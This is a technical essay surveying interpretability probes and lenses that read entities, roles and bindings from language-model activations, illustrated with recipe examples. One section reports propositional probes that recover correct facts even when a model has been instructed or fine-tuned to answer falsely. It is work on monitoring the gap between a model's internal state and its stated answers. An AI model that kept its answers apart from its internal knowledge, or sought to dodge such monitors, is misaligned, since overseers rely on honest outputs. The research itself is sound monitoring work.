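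$$w \cdot h + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w \cdot h + b > 0.$$

Adding the two gives $b > 0$. Now let $k$ be the activation for "flour, yeast". Neither order of that recipe contains sugar, so

$$w \cdot k + b \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w \cdot k + b \le 0,$$

which gives $b \le 0$, a contradiction.

The argument also limits how well a linear probe can do. Sugar is in six of the 12 possible recipes. If $b$ is positive, the probe gets at most one order right for each pair of ingredients without sugar. If $b$ is zero or negative, the same holds for each pair with sugar. Either way, it gets at least three recipes wrong, so its accuracy is at most 75%. A probe that detects sugar only when it comes first reaches that figure. But training a logistic probe on all 12 recipes doesn't produce this solution. Flipping the sign of $w$ leaves the loss unchanged, and because the loss is convex, $w = 0$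 minimizes it. The probe therefore ends up at the base rate of 50%, as it would if the activation held no information about sugar.

Yet anyone can read the recipe off $h$, because the largest coordinate marks the first ingredient and the smallest marks the second. A linear classifier can find the first ingredient by scoring each ingredient by its coordinate and picking the highest score. To find the second, it reverses the signs of the scores and again picks the highest. The presence probe failed because of the question it had to answer, since the same kind of probe can name the ingredient in a given position.

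This works because the ingredients are one-hot and different from each other. It is not exact unbinding, because $r_2 = -r_1$ and no number $u$ satisfies both $1 \cdot u = 1$ and $-1 \cdot u = 0$. "Sugar, sugar" and "salt, salt" both give a vector of zeros. A probe that can square coordinates would also detect sugar, since the square of the sugar coordinate is 1 when sugar is in either place and 0 when there is none. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a quadratic probe in its tests of who does what to whom in a sentence, because a linear probe may not be able to read a role from a product of role and filler.

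A model with thousands of coordinates has room for many independent roles, so it has no obvious need for a code like the second one. The small recurrent networks that stored symbols in layers show that a network can learn unusual codes when it lacks that room.

### Fitting the formula to real networks

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested how closely tensor products match the vectors inside trained networks. They began with small recurrent networks (plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs). Each network read a list of six symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 20, and compressed it into a single state, from which it had to repeat the list or write it backwards. All the networks learned to do this perfectly.

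Zhang and McCoy then built a replacement for the half of the network that reads the list. It never processes the symbols one after another. It receives pairs such as "symbol 7 in place 2", looks up a learned vector for the symbol and one for the place, and computes

$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}\Big) + b,$$

where "vec" writes the grid as one long vector, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift it to match the network's own coordinates. They trained this encoder to reproduce the network's states, then handed its output to the other half of the network, which they had left unchanged. The network still wrote the correct list 99.97% of the time on average, a measure they call substitution accuracy. The encoder also reproduced about 94% of the variation in the states (an average $R^2$ of 0.9385). For the plain RNN that reversed lists, the figure was only 83%, but the output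 was still always right, so the variation that the encoder missed there didn't matter for the task.

For large language models, they used 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The roles were subject, verb and object, and the activation came from the full stop at the last layer.

| Model | $R^2$ on new sentences |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 |
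| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 |

This leaves between a quarter and just over a third of the variation unexplained, even though the sentences differ in only three words. Three models trained specifically to turn sentences into vectors scored 0.90 or more. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because they were not trained to summarise a sentence at the full stop.

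A good fit is also weaker evidence for tensor products than it seems. The encoder for the language models had 256 coordinates for the words and four for the roles. With that many coordinates, the products for all the word-role pairs can be linearly independent, and $W$ can then send each pair to any vector. The encoder could give "actor as subject" and "actor as object" two unrelated vectors and fit just as well. So a high $R^2$ shows that the activation is close to a sum with one term for each role, but not that "actor" contributes the same thing in both roles.

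A better test is to leave some combinations out of training, because an encoder with unrelated vectors couldn't predict them. When Zhang and McCoy removed six symbol-place pairs from the training lists and tested on lists that contained them, substitution accuracy averaged 94%. It stayed at 100% for the plain RNNs and fell to 82% for the GRU that copied lists. For sentences, they ran this test only on the sentence-embedding models, and the average $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.95. McCoy and Soulos's team also report success with new combinations. After they changed "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". I find this edit more convincing than the fit because it depends on the word and its role being separable.

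### Probes that nobody trained

If an activation is a tensor product, unbinding should produce a working probe without any further training. Zhang and McCoy built such probes from their encoders in three steps:

1. undo $W$ and $b$ to recover an approximate grid from the activation;
2. multiply by $u_j$ to get the filler in place $j$;
3. compare the result with the vector of every possible filler and choose the best match.

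Every step is linear, so together they form a linear probe. The first step is the least well-founded because, for the plain RNN, it has to recover a grid of 4,096 entries from a state with 256 coordinates, a problem with no unique solution. Zhang and McCoy used an approximate inverse with a carefully tuned setting, and say they can't explain in principle why it works so well.

The table compares these probes with ones trained in the usual way to predict the symbol at each position in the input list. Each cell gives the percent accuracy of the trained probe, then of the constructed one.

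| Place | RNN, copying | GRU, reversing | LSTM, copying | LSTM, reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 / 99.3 | 58.7 / 57.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 65.9 / 75.6 |
| 2 | 100.0 / 95.3 | 85.8 / 76.7 | 97.8 / 95.3 | 70.6 / 63.5 |
| 3 | 99.8 / 93.2 | 91.5 / 84.7 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 75.4 / 68.2 |
| 4 | 99.9 / 95.6 | 98.4 / 97.3 | 86.7 / 88.1 | 87.1 / 82.7 |
| 5 | 100.0 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 85.1 / 71.7 | 98.9 / 98.8 |
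| 6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 96.2 / 98.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

The trained probes average 93.8% and the constructed ones 91.5% across all six networks and six positions. Both kinds mostly do badly at the same positions, which suggests that they read the same code. The largest gap between them is 13 points, at the fifth position of the LSTM that copies.

The low scores are false negatives. The GRU reverses every list correctly, so its state must contain the first symbol, but the trained probe identifies that symbol only 58.7% of the time. Zhang and McCoy take this as a sign that GRUs and LSTMs hold lists in a form that linear probes can't fully recover. That may be right, but the constructed probe is also linear, and it beats the trained one by ten points at the first position of the LSTM that reverses lists. A fully trained probe with the same input should have done at least as well.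 The trained probes had only five passes through the data, and they may also have received less of the LSTM's state than the encoder reproduced.

On the sentences, constructed probes again performed nearly as well as trained ones in most cases, including for the three language models. The largest published drop was for the subject in ModernBERT, a sentence-embedding model, from 99.3% with the trained probe to 89.6% with the constructed one.

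A researcher can also train a decoder of this form directly. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg did so for the Othello model in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), with the 64 squares as roles and "mine", "yours" and "empty" as fillers. Their probe turns the activation into a grid $B$ and scores filler $c$ on square $s$ as $r_s^{\top} B f_c$. The 64 role vectors had only 52 coordinates each, so they couldn't be linearly independent, and exact unbinding was impossible. With approximate unbinding, the probe still reached 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes.

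With 64 coordinates, such a probe can copy any set of linear probes exactly, so its accuracy would not be evidence of shared structure. Its success with only 52 shows that the directions for different squares have something in common, though the reduction is modest. Sharing could matter more for rare ingredients, because a decoder that uses one vector for saffron in all places can learn from every recipe with saffron, while a separate probe for the seventh place learns only from recipes where saffron comes seventh.

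### Choosing the places

All of these decoders need someone to define the positions. Zhang and McCoy defined them by hand and used only lists of six symbols and sentences that follow one pattern. A recipe may have three ingredients or fifteen, and they may appear in a list, in the instructions, or in both.

With lists of different lengths, even the direction of counting matters. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat lists of one to six digits, and fitted the same kind of encoder with several sets of roles. For a network that reads from left to right, substitution accuracy depended heavily on the choice:

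| How the encoder numbers the places | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the left and from the right together | over 99% |
| From the left | 87% |
| From the right | 11% |

A researcher who had tried only the last set might have concluded that the network didn't record the order of the digits. Lists of a fixed length can't reveal this kind of mistake, because when every list has six items, the second from the left is always the fifth from the right, so both ways of counting fit equally well.

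The wrong set of roles can also mix up two lists. Smolensky points out that if a network adds the pairs "ab" and "cd" using the roles "first" and "second", the result is the same as for "ad" and "cb". The recipe with two bowls has this problem if the count restarts at each bowl. Flour and salt are then both first, sugar and yeast are both second, and the sum is the same whether the sugar is with the flour or with the salt. Counting through the whole recipe avoids the problem, as do roles such as "second in the blue bowl".

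It also helps to fit an encoder that gives every item the same role and so ignores order. In the 2018 experiments, this encoder failed on lists of digits, but for four older sentence-encoding models it did nearly as well on most tests as the encoders that use position. If it does equally well on recipes, the success of the encoder that uses position doesn't show that the activation contains any information about order.

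Using a position decoder to detect an ingredient has its own drawbacks. The decoder needs an "empty" output, or it will name a tenth ingredient in a recipe that has nine. To find out whether sugar is present, the researcher has to run the decoder at every place, and each run could produce a false alarm. If the decoder wrongly names sugar 1% of the time at each of ten places, and these errors are independent, it will report sugar in $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$ of the recipes without any.

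### When flour always comes first

Real recipes tend to list certain ingredients in certain positions. If most of them begin with flour, always guessing flour for the first position gives high accuracy, and a decoder has to exceed that base rate.

But a decoder can beat the base rate without reading the order. Suppose that every recipe uses some selection of ingredients but always lists them in the same order: flour, sugar, salt, yeast. A decoder that detects only which ingredients are present can then infer each one's position. If it detects sugar and yeast but no flour or salt, sugar must be first. The decoder uses the activation and gets every position right, but it has read no information about order. Shuffling the labels among recipes wouldn't reveal this, because the decoder would fail on the shuffled labels just as one that reads order would.

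The control that does expose it is to shuffle the ingredients in the text itself:

1. write each ingredient list in several random orders;
2. run the model on every version and take the activation at the same point, such as the end of the list;
3. test the decoder that was trained on the usual order;
4. train a new decoder on shuffled lists, with all versions of a recipe in either the training set or the test set;
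5. report the accuracy of both for each place.

Once the order is random, a decoder that uses only which four ingredients are present can't exceed 25% accuracy at any position. If the old decoder falls to that level and the new one doesn't, the old one relied on the usual ingredient order, even though the activation contains the actual order. Rotating the list instead of shuffling it isn't enough, because sugar follows flour in three of the four rotations of "flour, sugar, salt, yeast", and a decoder could still infer one ingredient's position from the other's.

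If the new decoder also fails, the model may represent unusual orders less accurately than familiar ones. Asking the model to repeat the shuffled list would help show whether the model lost the order or the decoder failed to read it. The shuffling control also suits ingredient lists better than instructions, because reordering instructions can change the recipe, for example by moving "add the yeast" to after the baking.

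Shuffling breaks the link between an ingredient and its usual position, but the position can still be tied to other facts. If the red bowl always comes second, a decoder for "in the red bowl" may detect only "second". Dawlah and McMillin's team faced the same problem with sentences, where the person who acts usually comes first. They wrote sentences in sets of four, covering every combination of the same person acting or being acted upon and coming first or second. The equivalent for recipes would put the sugar in the red or blue bowl and mention it first or second, with each combination appearing equally often.

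## Probes that read several entities from one token

A decoder can number the items in a list by counting back from the token it reads, rather than from one end of the list. The item that the text is describing at that token comes first, then the one before it, and so on. Bogdan and Lindsey designed a *multi-slot probe* that can learn this numbering by itself. They wanted to know whether one activation contains information about several characters, and whether the model encodes an earlier character differently from the current one. They call each of these encodings a slot.

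Bogdan and Lindsey ran 10,000 prompts through Qwen3-32B, each introducing eight characters for a story. Four sentences about each character imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. One character, for example, collects smooth stones from riverbeds and handles them during meetings. The researchers took the activation at the full stop of each of these 32 sentences, at layer 45 of 64.

### How the multi-slot probe works

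Suppose a prompt describes Alice and then Bob. At a full stop in Bob's description, the probe has to predict both Bob's trait and Alice's from the same activation. It has two kinds of parts:

- $K$ linear classifiers, one for each slot. All the characters share them, and each can learn a different way of reading the 15 traits.
- Eight routers, one for each character in order of introduction. A router determines how much each slot counts towards the prediction for its character.

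From the activation $h_t$ at token $t$, the router $R_e$ for character $e$ computes one weight per slot:

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h_t).$$

These weights add up to one. Each classifier $W_k$ computes a score for every trait, $z_{k,t} = W_k^{\top} h_t$. The probe then adds up the scores, weighted by the router, and turns them into probabilities:

$$p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big).$$

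In a made-up case with two slots and two traits, slot 1 gives "calm" a score of 4 and "brave" 0 at Bob's full stop, while slot 2 gives "calm" 0 and "brave" 4. If Bob's router weights the slots 0.9 and 0.1, his scores are 3.6 for "calm" and 0.4 for "brave". If Alice's router weights them 0.1 and 0.9, her scores are 0.4 for "calm" and 3.6 for "brave", so the probe reads "calm" for Bob and "brave" for Alice from the same activation.

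Every activation serves as a training example for each character introduced so far, so a full stop in the third description gives three examples. A prompt yields $4 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) = 144$. If $y_e$ is the true trait of character $e$ and $t_e$ is the first full stop in that character's description, the loss for one prompt is

$$L = \sum_{e=1}^{8}\; \sum_{t \ge t_e} -\log p_{e,t}(y_e).$$

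Training adjusts the classifiers and routers together to reduce this loss, which does not specify what any slot should mean. Bogdan and Lindsey tested the probe on the 20% of prompts they held out from training.

### The current character and the one before

In the main experiment, with four slots, the probe was almost always right about the character being described. It was also accurate about the preceding character but much less accurate about earlier ones, except the first, whose trait remained readable deep into the text. The routers had assigned one slot to the current character and another to the preceding one, whichever characters those were. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity* and *prior-entity* slots.

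The overall accuracies look low:

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 58.2% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

Of the 144 predictions, 32 concern the current character, 28 the preceding one, and 84 characters at least two back. With a single slot the routers have no effect, because the only weight is always 1, so the probe has to predict the same trait for every character. If it always predicted the current character's trait, and this matched the other characters' traits by chance one time in 15, it would score 27.4%. A probe that predicted the current and preceding characters' traits correctly and the rest at the same chance rate would score 45.6%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B score slightly above 27.4% with one slot and slightly above 45.6% with two.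 Qwen3-0.6B also scores slightly above the first figure with one slot, but falls slightly short of the second with two.

A router's weights depend on the activation, so the whole probe is not strictly linear and might find a pattern that depends on its design. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore also trained a separate linear probe for every combination of full stop and character. These probes were accurate for the same characters at the same places, but their overall accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 56.3% for the probe with four slots. They probably did worse because they had less training data. Each separate probe learned from 8,000 activations, while a shared classifier learns about the preceding character from every description after the first.

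The weights of the two main slots are almost uncorrelated (r = .11), so a probe trained on the current character's trait would poorly detect the same trait one character later. The model may still store the traits in similar directions. When two stored directions overlap, a linear readout has to cancel the overlap, as unbinding does, and this can make its weights look unrelated.

Bogdan and Lindsey also measured how similar each trait's weights were to every other trait's within each slot, then correlated the two slots' similarities. The correlation should be high if the model used the same trait vectors in both slots and only rotated them, but it was .34. Noise could explain part of the shortfall, since the probe reads the preceding character less accurately, but the result gives little support to a simple tensor product in which "patient" has the same vector in every role.

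The two slots also appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The current-entity slot held the user's character during the user's turn and the assistant's character during the assistant's turn, so the slots did not correspond to the two speakers. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites a related finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. Additional slots for characters from further back in the text varied between models and kinds of text, and Qwen3-0.6B showed none.

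### Which copy the model uses

If Alice's trait is readable from both her own tokens and Bob's, the model might use either copy. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with lists of six characters (Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine) described in sentences such as "Alice is tall". They asked four kinds of question, with 200 trials for each.

For "Who came after Alice?", they prepared a second list in which Alice and Carol swapped places, so that David came after Alice. They then copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first. Those two sentences have the same words in both lists, with Bob third and David fifth, so the main difference is who came before them. The model became more likely to answer "David" and less likely to answer "Bob".

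They also patched attention *keys* and *values* separately. A token's key determines how much attention it gets, and its value is what attention copies from it. Patching the keys had more effect than patching the values, as one would expect if the model answers by searching for the token marked "preceded by Alice".

The question of whether any neighbours have opposite traits needed another method. An activation patched from a list that contains a conflict might already include the conclusion that there is one. Bogdan and Lindsey instead took 1,000 other lists and computed $v_{\text{prior}}(x)$, the average activation at a trait word when the preceding character has trait $x$. To create a conflict between tall Alice and cool Bob, they added

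$$0.1\,\big(v_{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v_{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\big)$$

at the word "cool". This should change what the activation encodes about Alice and leave Bob's trait alone.

When the question was "Is anyone tall?", they patched from a list where Alice is tall into one where she is funny. When the task was to name the tall character, they swapped Alice's and Carol's traits in the second list. The table gives the effect of changing each copy.

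| Question | Character's own tokens | Next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | large effect | answer moves towards David |
| Do neighbours have opposite traits? | unclear | "yes" becomes more likely |
| Is anyone tall? | "yes" becomes more likely | almost no effect |
| What is the tall character called? | answer changes | no effect |

The result for conflicts is unclear at the character's own tokens. Adding the vector and subtracting it both made "yes" more likely there, which suggests that the change simply disrupted the model. At the next character's tokens, adding and subtracting had opposite effects, but only when the researchers changed the input to the feed-forward layers. Changing the keys and values had no effect. The model therefore seems to compare Alice with Bob at Bob's token, where information about both is available.

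The unchanged answer to the name question is weak evidence, because the patch left Alice's own tokens alone and they still give the original answer. The result for "Is anyone tall?" is good evidence that the copy on Bob's tokens has little effect on the answer. That list contains no tall character before the patch, so a model that used the copy should have answered yes.

The four tests show that the model uses information about the preceding character for some questions and not others. The link to the directions the multi-slot probe found is an inference, because the tests replace whole activations or add averages, and none of them changes the activation along the probe's weights. They also use one-word traits instead of long descriptions.

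### Two facts on one word

The model can answer most questions without the copy on Bob's tokens, because it can look back at Alice's tokens. For a case where looking back would not help, Bogdan and Lindsey chose "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a sentence in which the two people swap verbs and the object is "drinks". At "food", the model has to link Alice to preparing it and Bob to consuming it. They asked the model about each of the four links in 100 such pairs of sentences, and it had to complete each answer with one word.

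Chance is 50%, but a score of 75% would still not count as success, because a model could reach it by storing one link correctly on each object and guessing the other. It would answer half the questions from the stored links and get half of the rest right by luck. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

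Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the mistakes don't come from the vocabulary or the number of facts. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name can carry one link. Nobody has looked inside the models that passed, which might store both links on "food" or put one on the full stop. A model that reasons in writing can also avoid the problem by first restating the sentence as two separate facts.

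### Building facts from separate probes

Unlike the multi-slot probe, which reads several characters from one token, *propositional probes* read each word at its own token and then work out which words belong together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built them for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gives each of two people a country, a job and a favourite food, and the probes output a list of six facts, such as "Carol likes apples".

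The method uses a linear probe for each of four categories, which contain 60 names, 16 countries, 14 jobs and 41 foods. The vector for "garlic", for example, is the average activation of that word minus the average over all foods. At every token in a text, the food probe picks the food whose vector has the highest dot product with the activation, or no food if none exceeds a threshold. All the foods have two tokens, and the information was at the second, which fits the advice to look for baking powder at "powder".

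A pairing step then assigns each country, job and food to the person whose activation matches it best. Comparing whole activations wouldn't work, since "Carol" and "apples" have little in common as words. What they should share is a binding ID. Feng and colleagues looked for the directions that contain these labels as follows:

1. Take a text in which John lives in Spain and Mary in Singapore. Move the two people's labels to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. The model can now only guess who lives where.
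2. Add a vector $x$ to John's activation and subtract it from Mary's. Add $y$ to Spain's and subtract it from Singapore's.
3. Measure $F(x,y)$, the average probability the model gives to the correct country. Without any change it is 0.5.
4. Find the pairs of directions that raise $F$ together, by computing the matrix of second derivatives $H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F$.
5. Keep the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120.

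If the columns of $U$ are these directions and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds their strengths, the match between the activations at tokens $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(s,t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t.$$

To check the directions, Feng and colleagues took a text about three people and exchanged only these 50 components between two of them. The model then swapped where the two lived. Exchanges involving the third person also worked, although the search for the directions had used texts with only two people.

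Feng and colleagues trained the word probes on sentences made from a fixed template. They tested the probes on new template sentences, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. "All six" is the share of texts with every fact right and no wrong ones added. "Overlap" is the number of correct facts divided by the number of distinct facts across the true list and the probe's list, so a probe that lists five of the six facts and one wrong one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

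| Text | Probes: all six | Asking: all six | Probes: overlap | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Story | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Most errors in the stories seem to come from the word probes rather than the pairing. The name, food, country and job probes found exactly the right words in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of stories. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in 68% of stories, so even perfect pairing could not do much better than that. In Spanish, the food probe fell to 58%, the lowest of the four. Translation leaves "Carol" unchanged but turns "apples" into "manzanas", which may explain why the name probe stays so accurate.

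Pairing still affects the overlap score. With 50 random directions instead of the ones they had found, the overlap on template sentences dropped to 0.33, which is the score a probe gets if it finds all the words but pairs only half of them correctly.

Word order also affects the pairing. When a text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before the country of "the former", the probes paired both countries correctly in 44% of texts. Guessing would give 25%, and pairing names and countries by order of mention would give 0%. The 50 directions therefore contain some information about who lives where as well as about order. Requiring the probes to give each person a different country raised this to 76%.

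### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

Feng and colleagues also tested the probes on texts that they expected the model to answer questions about incorrectly. One set began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." On template sentences in this set, the model's answers to direct questions got all six facts right in only 7% of cases, while the probes got them all right in 98%. The instruction came before the facts, so it could have changed how the model represented them, but apparently it did not.

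In another test, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, and its answers no longer contained any correct facts. The probes stayed far more accurate than the answers, though the training affected them too. Their overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.68, and they recovered all six facts in only 9% of texts.

A final test used texts that state the genders of two people with different jobs. When the genders went against stereotype, the model's answers and the pairing of genders with jobs were both less accurate, but the pairing was less affected. Part of the bias therefore seems to arise when the model links the words, and a probe that reads those links will also have that part of the bias.

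These errors were all provoked in some way. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied ordinary mistakes instead. Their prompts assign eight tasks to eight entities, continue with 64 random tokens, and then ask for one entity's task. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question and tested it on prompts that the model got wrong. Across 14 models, the probe predicted the correct task in 32% of these cases on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight tasks. When they kept the list the same and asked about another entity, the probe's prediction generally changed to match, so it wasn't just detecting the latest task.

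Accuracy on wrong answers varied widely around the average, from 8% for Pythia-410M, which is below the guessing rate, to 65% for OPT-1.3B. All the models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the two best at the task made too few mistakes to be included.

Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the activation away from the task the model named and towards the one the probe decoded, without using the correct answer. On a similar set of prompts, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B went from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, already at 89%, gained less than one point. Information that goes unused in one answer can therefore still affect the output if someone strengthens it. The token's position may matter, because this activation comes from the token just before the answer, whereas the unused copy of Alice's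 trait was on a token in the list.

### If the characters were ingredients

None of these experiments used a recipe, so any claim here about recipes is an inference. That inference is better supported for propositional probes, whose list of foods includes butter, garlic and honey, than for the multi-slot probe.

If the slots carry over to a list such as "flour, sugar, salt, yeast", the activation at "salt" would contain salt in the current-entity slot and sugar in the prior-entity slot. A probe for sugar trained at the word "sugar" would probably miss it at "salt", because the weights for the two slots are very different. By the end of the list, yeast, salt and perhaps flour would be readable, but sugar would be hard to detect. A researcher who read only the last token might conclude that the model no longer had information about sugar, though the model could still retrieve it from the "sugar"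 token. Reading the activation at every ingredient would avoid this mistake.

This pattern might not hold for an ingredient list. Each character had four sentences, and the probe detected a trait that the text only implied. An ingredient may get a single word, and the one before it may be only two tokens back, so a probe could succeed by reading the nearby word itself. Bogdan and Lindsey also report that the division into slots breaks down when a turn in a conversation describes several characters, and most recipes name several ingredients in one sentence. In "Put the flour and the sugar in the blue bowl", it isn't clear whether the current entity at the full stop is the sugar or the bowl. A recipe with several sentences about the flour before any about the butter would be more like the character descriptions. Comparing it with a plain list of the same ingredients would show how much the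 slots depend on the format.

In propositional probes, the bowls could take the place of the people. The pairing step can match several ingredients to the same bowl, which the two-bowl recipe requires. But that recipe names the ingredients before the bowl, so the ingredient tokens can't yet encode which bowl they go in. Still, Feng and colleagues got good results with "Alice lives in France. Germany is where Bob lives", where the second country comes before its person. However, with only two pairs, the model could label Germany as belonging to someone other than Alice before it reaches Bob's name. With three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second pair from the third, so the current method might fail on a recipe with three or more bowls.

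Even if the pairing were perfect, the probes would make errors when an entity's state changes. After "Take the sugar out of the blue bowl", the activation at the first "sugar" is the same as before, so the probes would still indicate that the sugar is in the bowl. The probes might well pair "sugar" and "bowl" again in the new instruction, because they have no category for verbs such as "take out". Reading activations at the end of a question may not solve this either. When a later instruction replaced an entity's task, the probes of Ravulapalli and colleagues did little better than guessing on the answers that the model got wrong.

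## Readouts that need no labelled examples

A lens maps an activation to a ranked list of all the words in the model's vocabulary, so "saffron" can appear near the top even if nobody was looking for it. To train a probe for saffron, a researcher has to think of saffron first and then collect recipes with and without it. But without labels, the meaning of a high rank in the lens's list is ambiguous. If "sugar" ranks first, the recipe may have mentioned sugar, the model may be about to write the word, or the text may be about something sweet.

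### The logit lens and the tuned lens

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying this step to activations from earlier layers. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the *logit lens* computes

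$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where "norm" rescales the vector as the model itself does before its last step.

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that layer $\ell$ already stores "sugar" along the direction that "sugar" has at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises evidence against this assumption. Activations at distant layers vary in different ways, the lens favours certain tokens, its early-layer readouts are unreliable, and it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

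The *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

A researcher trains the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ on ordinary text so that the result matches the model's final prediction of the next token. These predictions serve as the training targets, so the text needs no labels.

Training a tuned lens to match the model's final next-token predictions also limits what it can show about entities. After "Take the sugar out of the blue", the next word is almost certainly "bowl". A tuned lens that ranks "bowl" first at every layer meets its training objective but gives the researcher no information about how the model represents the sugar.

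### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) proposed a correction that doesn't use the model's predictions as targets. The method, called the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes, both at that token and later. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

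A Jacobian is a table of such effects. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in coordinate $i$ of the final activation for each unit of a tiny change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. The entries differ from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

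The average covers every token $t$, every token $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

A made-up case with two coordinates shows what the matrix corrects. Suppose that the output matrix reads "salt" from the first coordinate and "sugar" from the second, but layer 10 stores sugar in the first coordinate and later layers move it to the second. Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens turns the layer 10 activation $(3, 0)$ into a score of 3 for salt and 0 for sugar. The Jacobian contains the move, so

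$$J h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the J-lens gives sugar the 3.

Averaging over prompts is meant to separate an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to say from its effect in one particular text. Averaging over later tokens matters because a model rarely repeats an entity straight away. After "Put the flour and the sugar", the next word is probably "in", but "sugar" may well come up again two sentences later. If pushing an activation in some direction makes "sugar" more likely at those later tokens across many texts, the J-lens links that direction to sugar. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, gives the example that a model may retrieve "basketball" at the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", long before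 the text calls for it. The review points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the present token do only slightly better than the logit lens in the original paper's tests, so most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from the later tokens.

The J-lens provides a linear probe for every word in the vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of word $w$ as

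$$\frac{d_\ell(w) \cdot h_\ell}{r}, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma^{\top} u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the word's row of $W_U$, $\Gamma$ contains fixed scaling factors, and $r$ is the same for all words and so doesn't affect their ranking. Unlike a trained probe, this one has no cutoff above which an item counts as present. Gurnee and colleagues choose one for each experiment, usually the top 10 or the top 25 words.

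### How it compares with the older lenses

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on prompts that require the model to work out a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, the model has to work out "spider" to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They used six kinds of prompt and counted how often each lens ranked the hidden word among its top $k$ at any layer, for a range of $k$ values.

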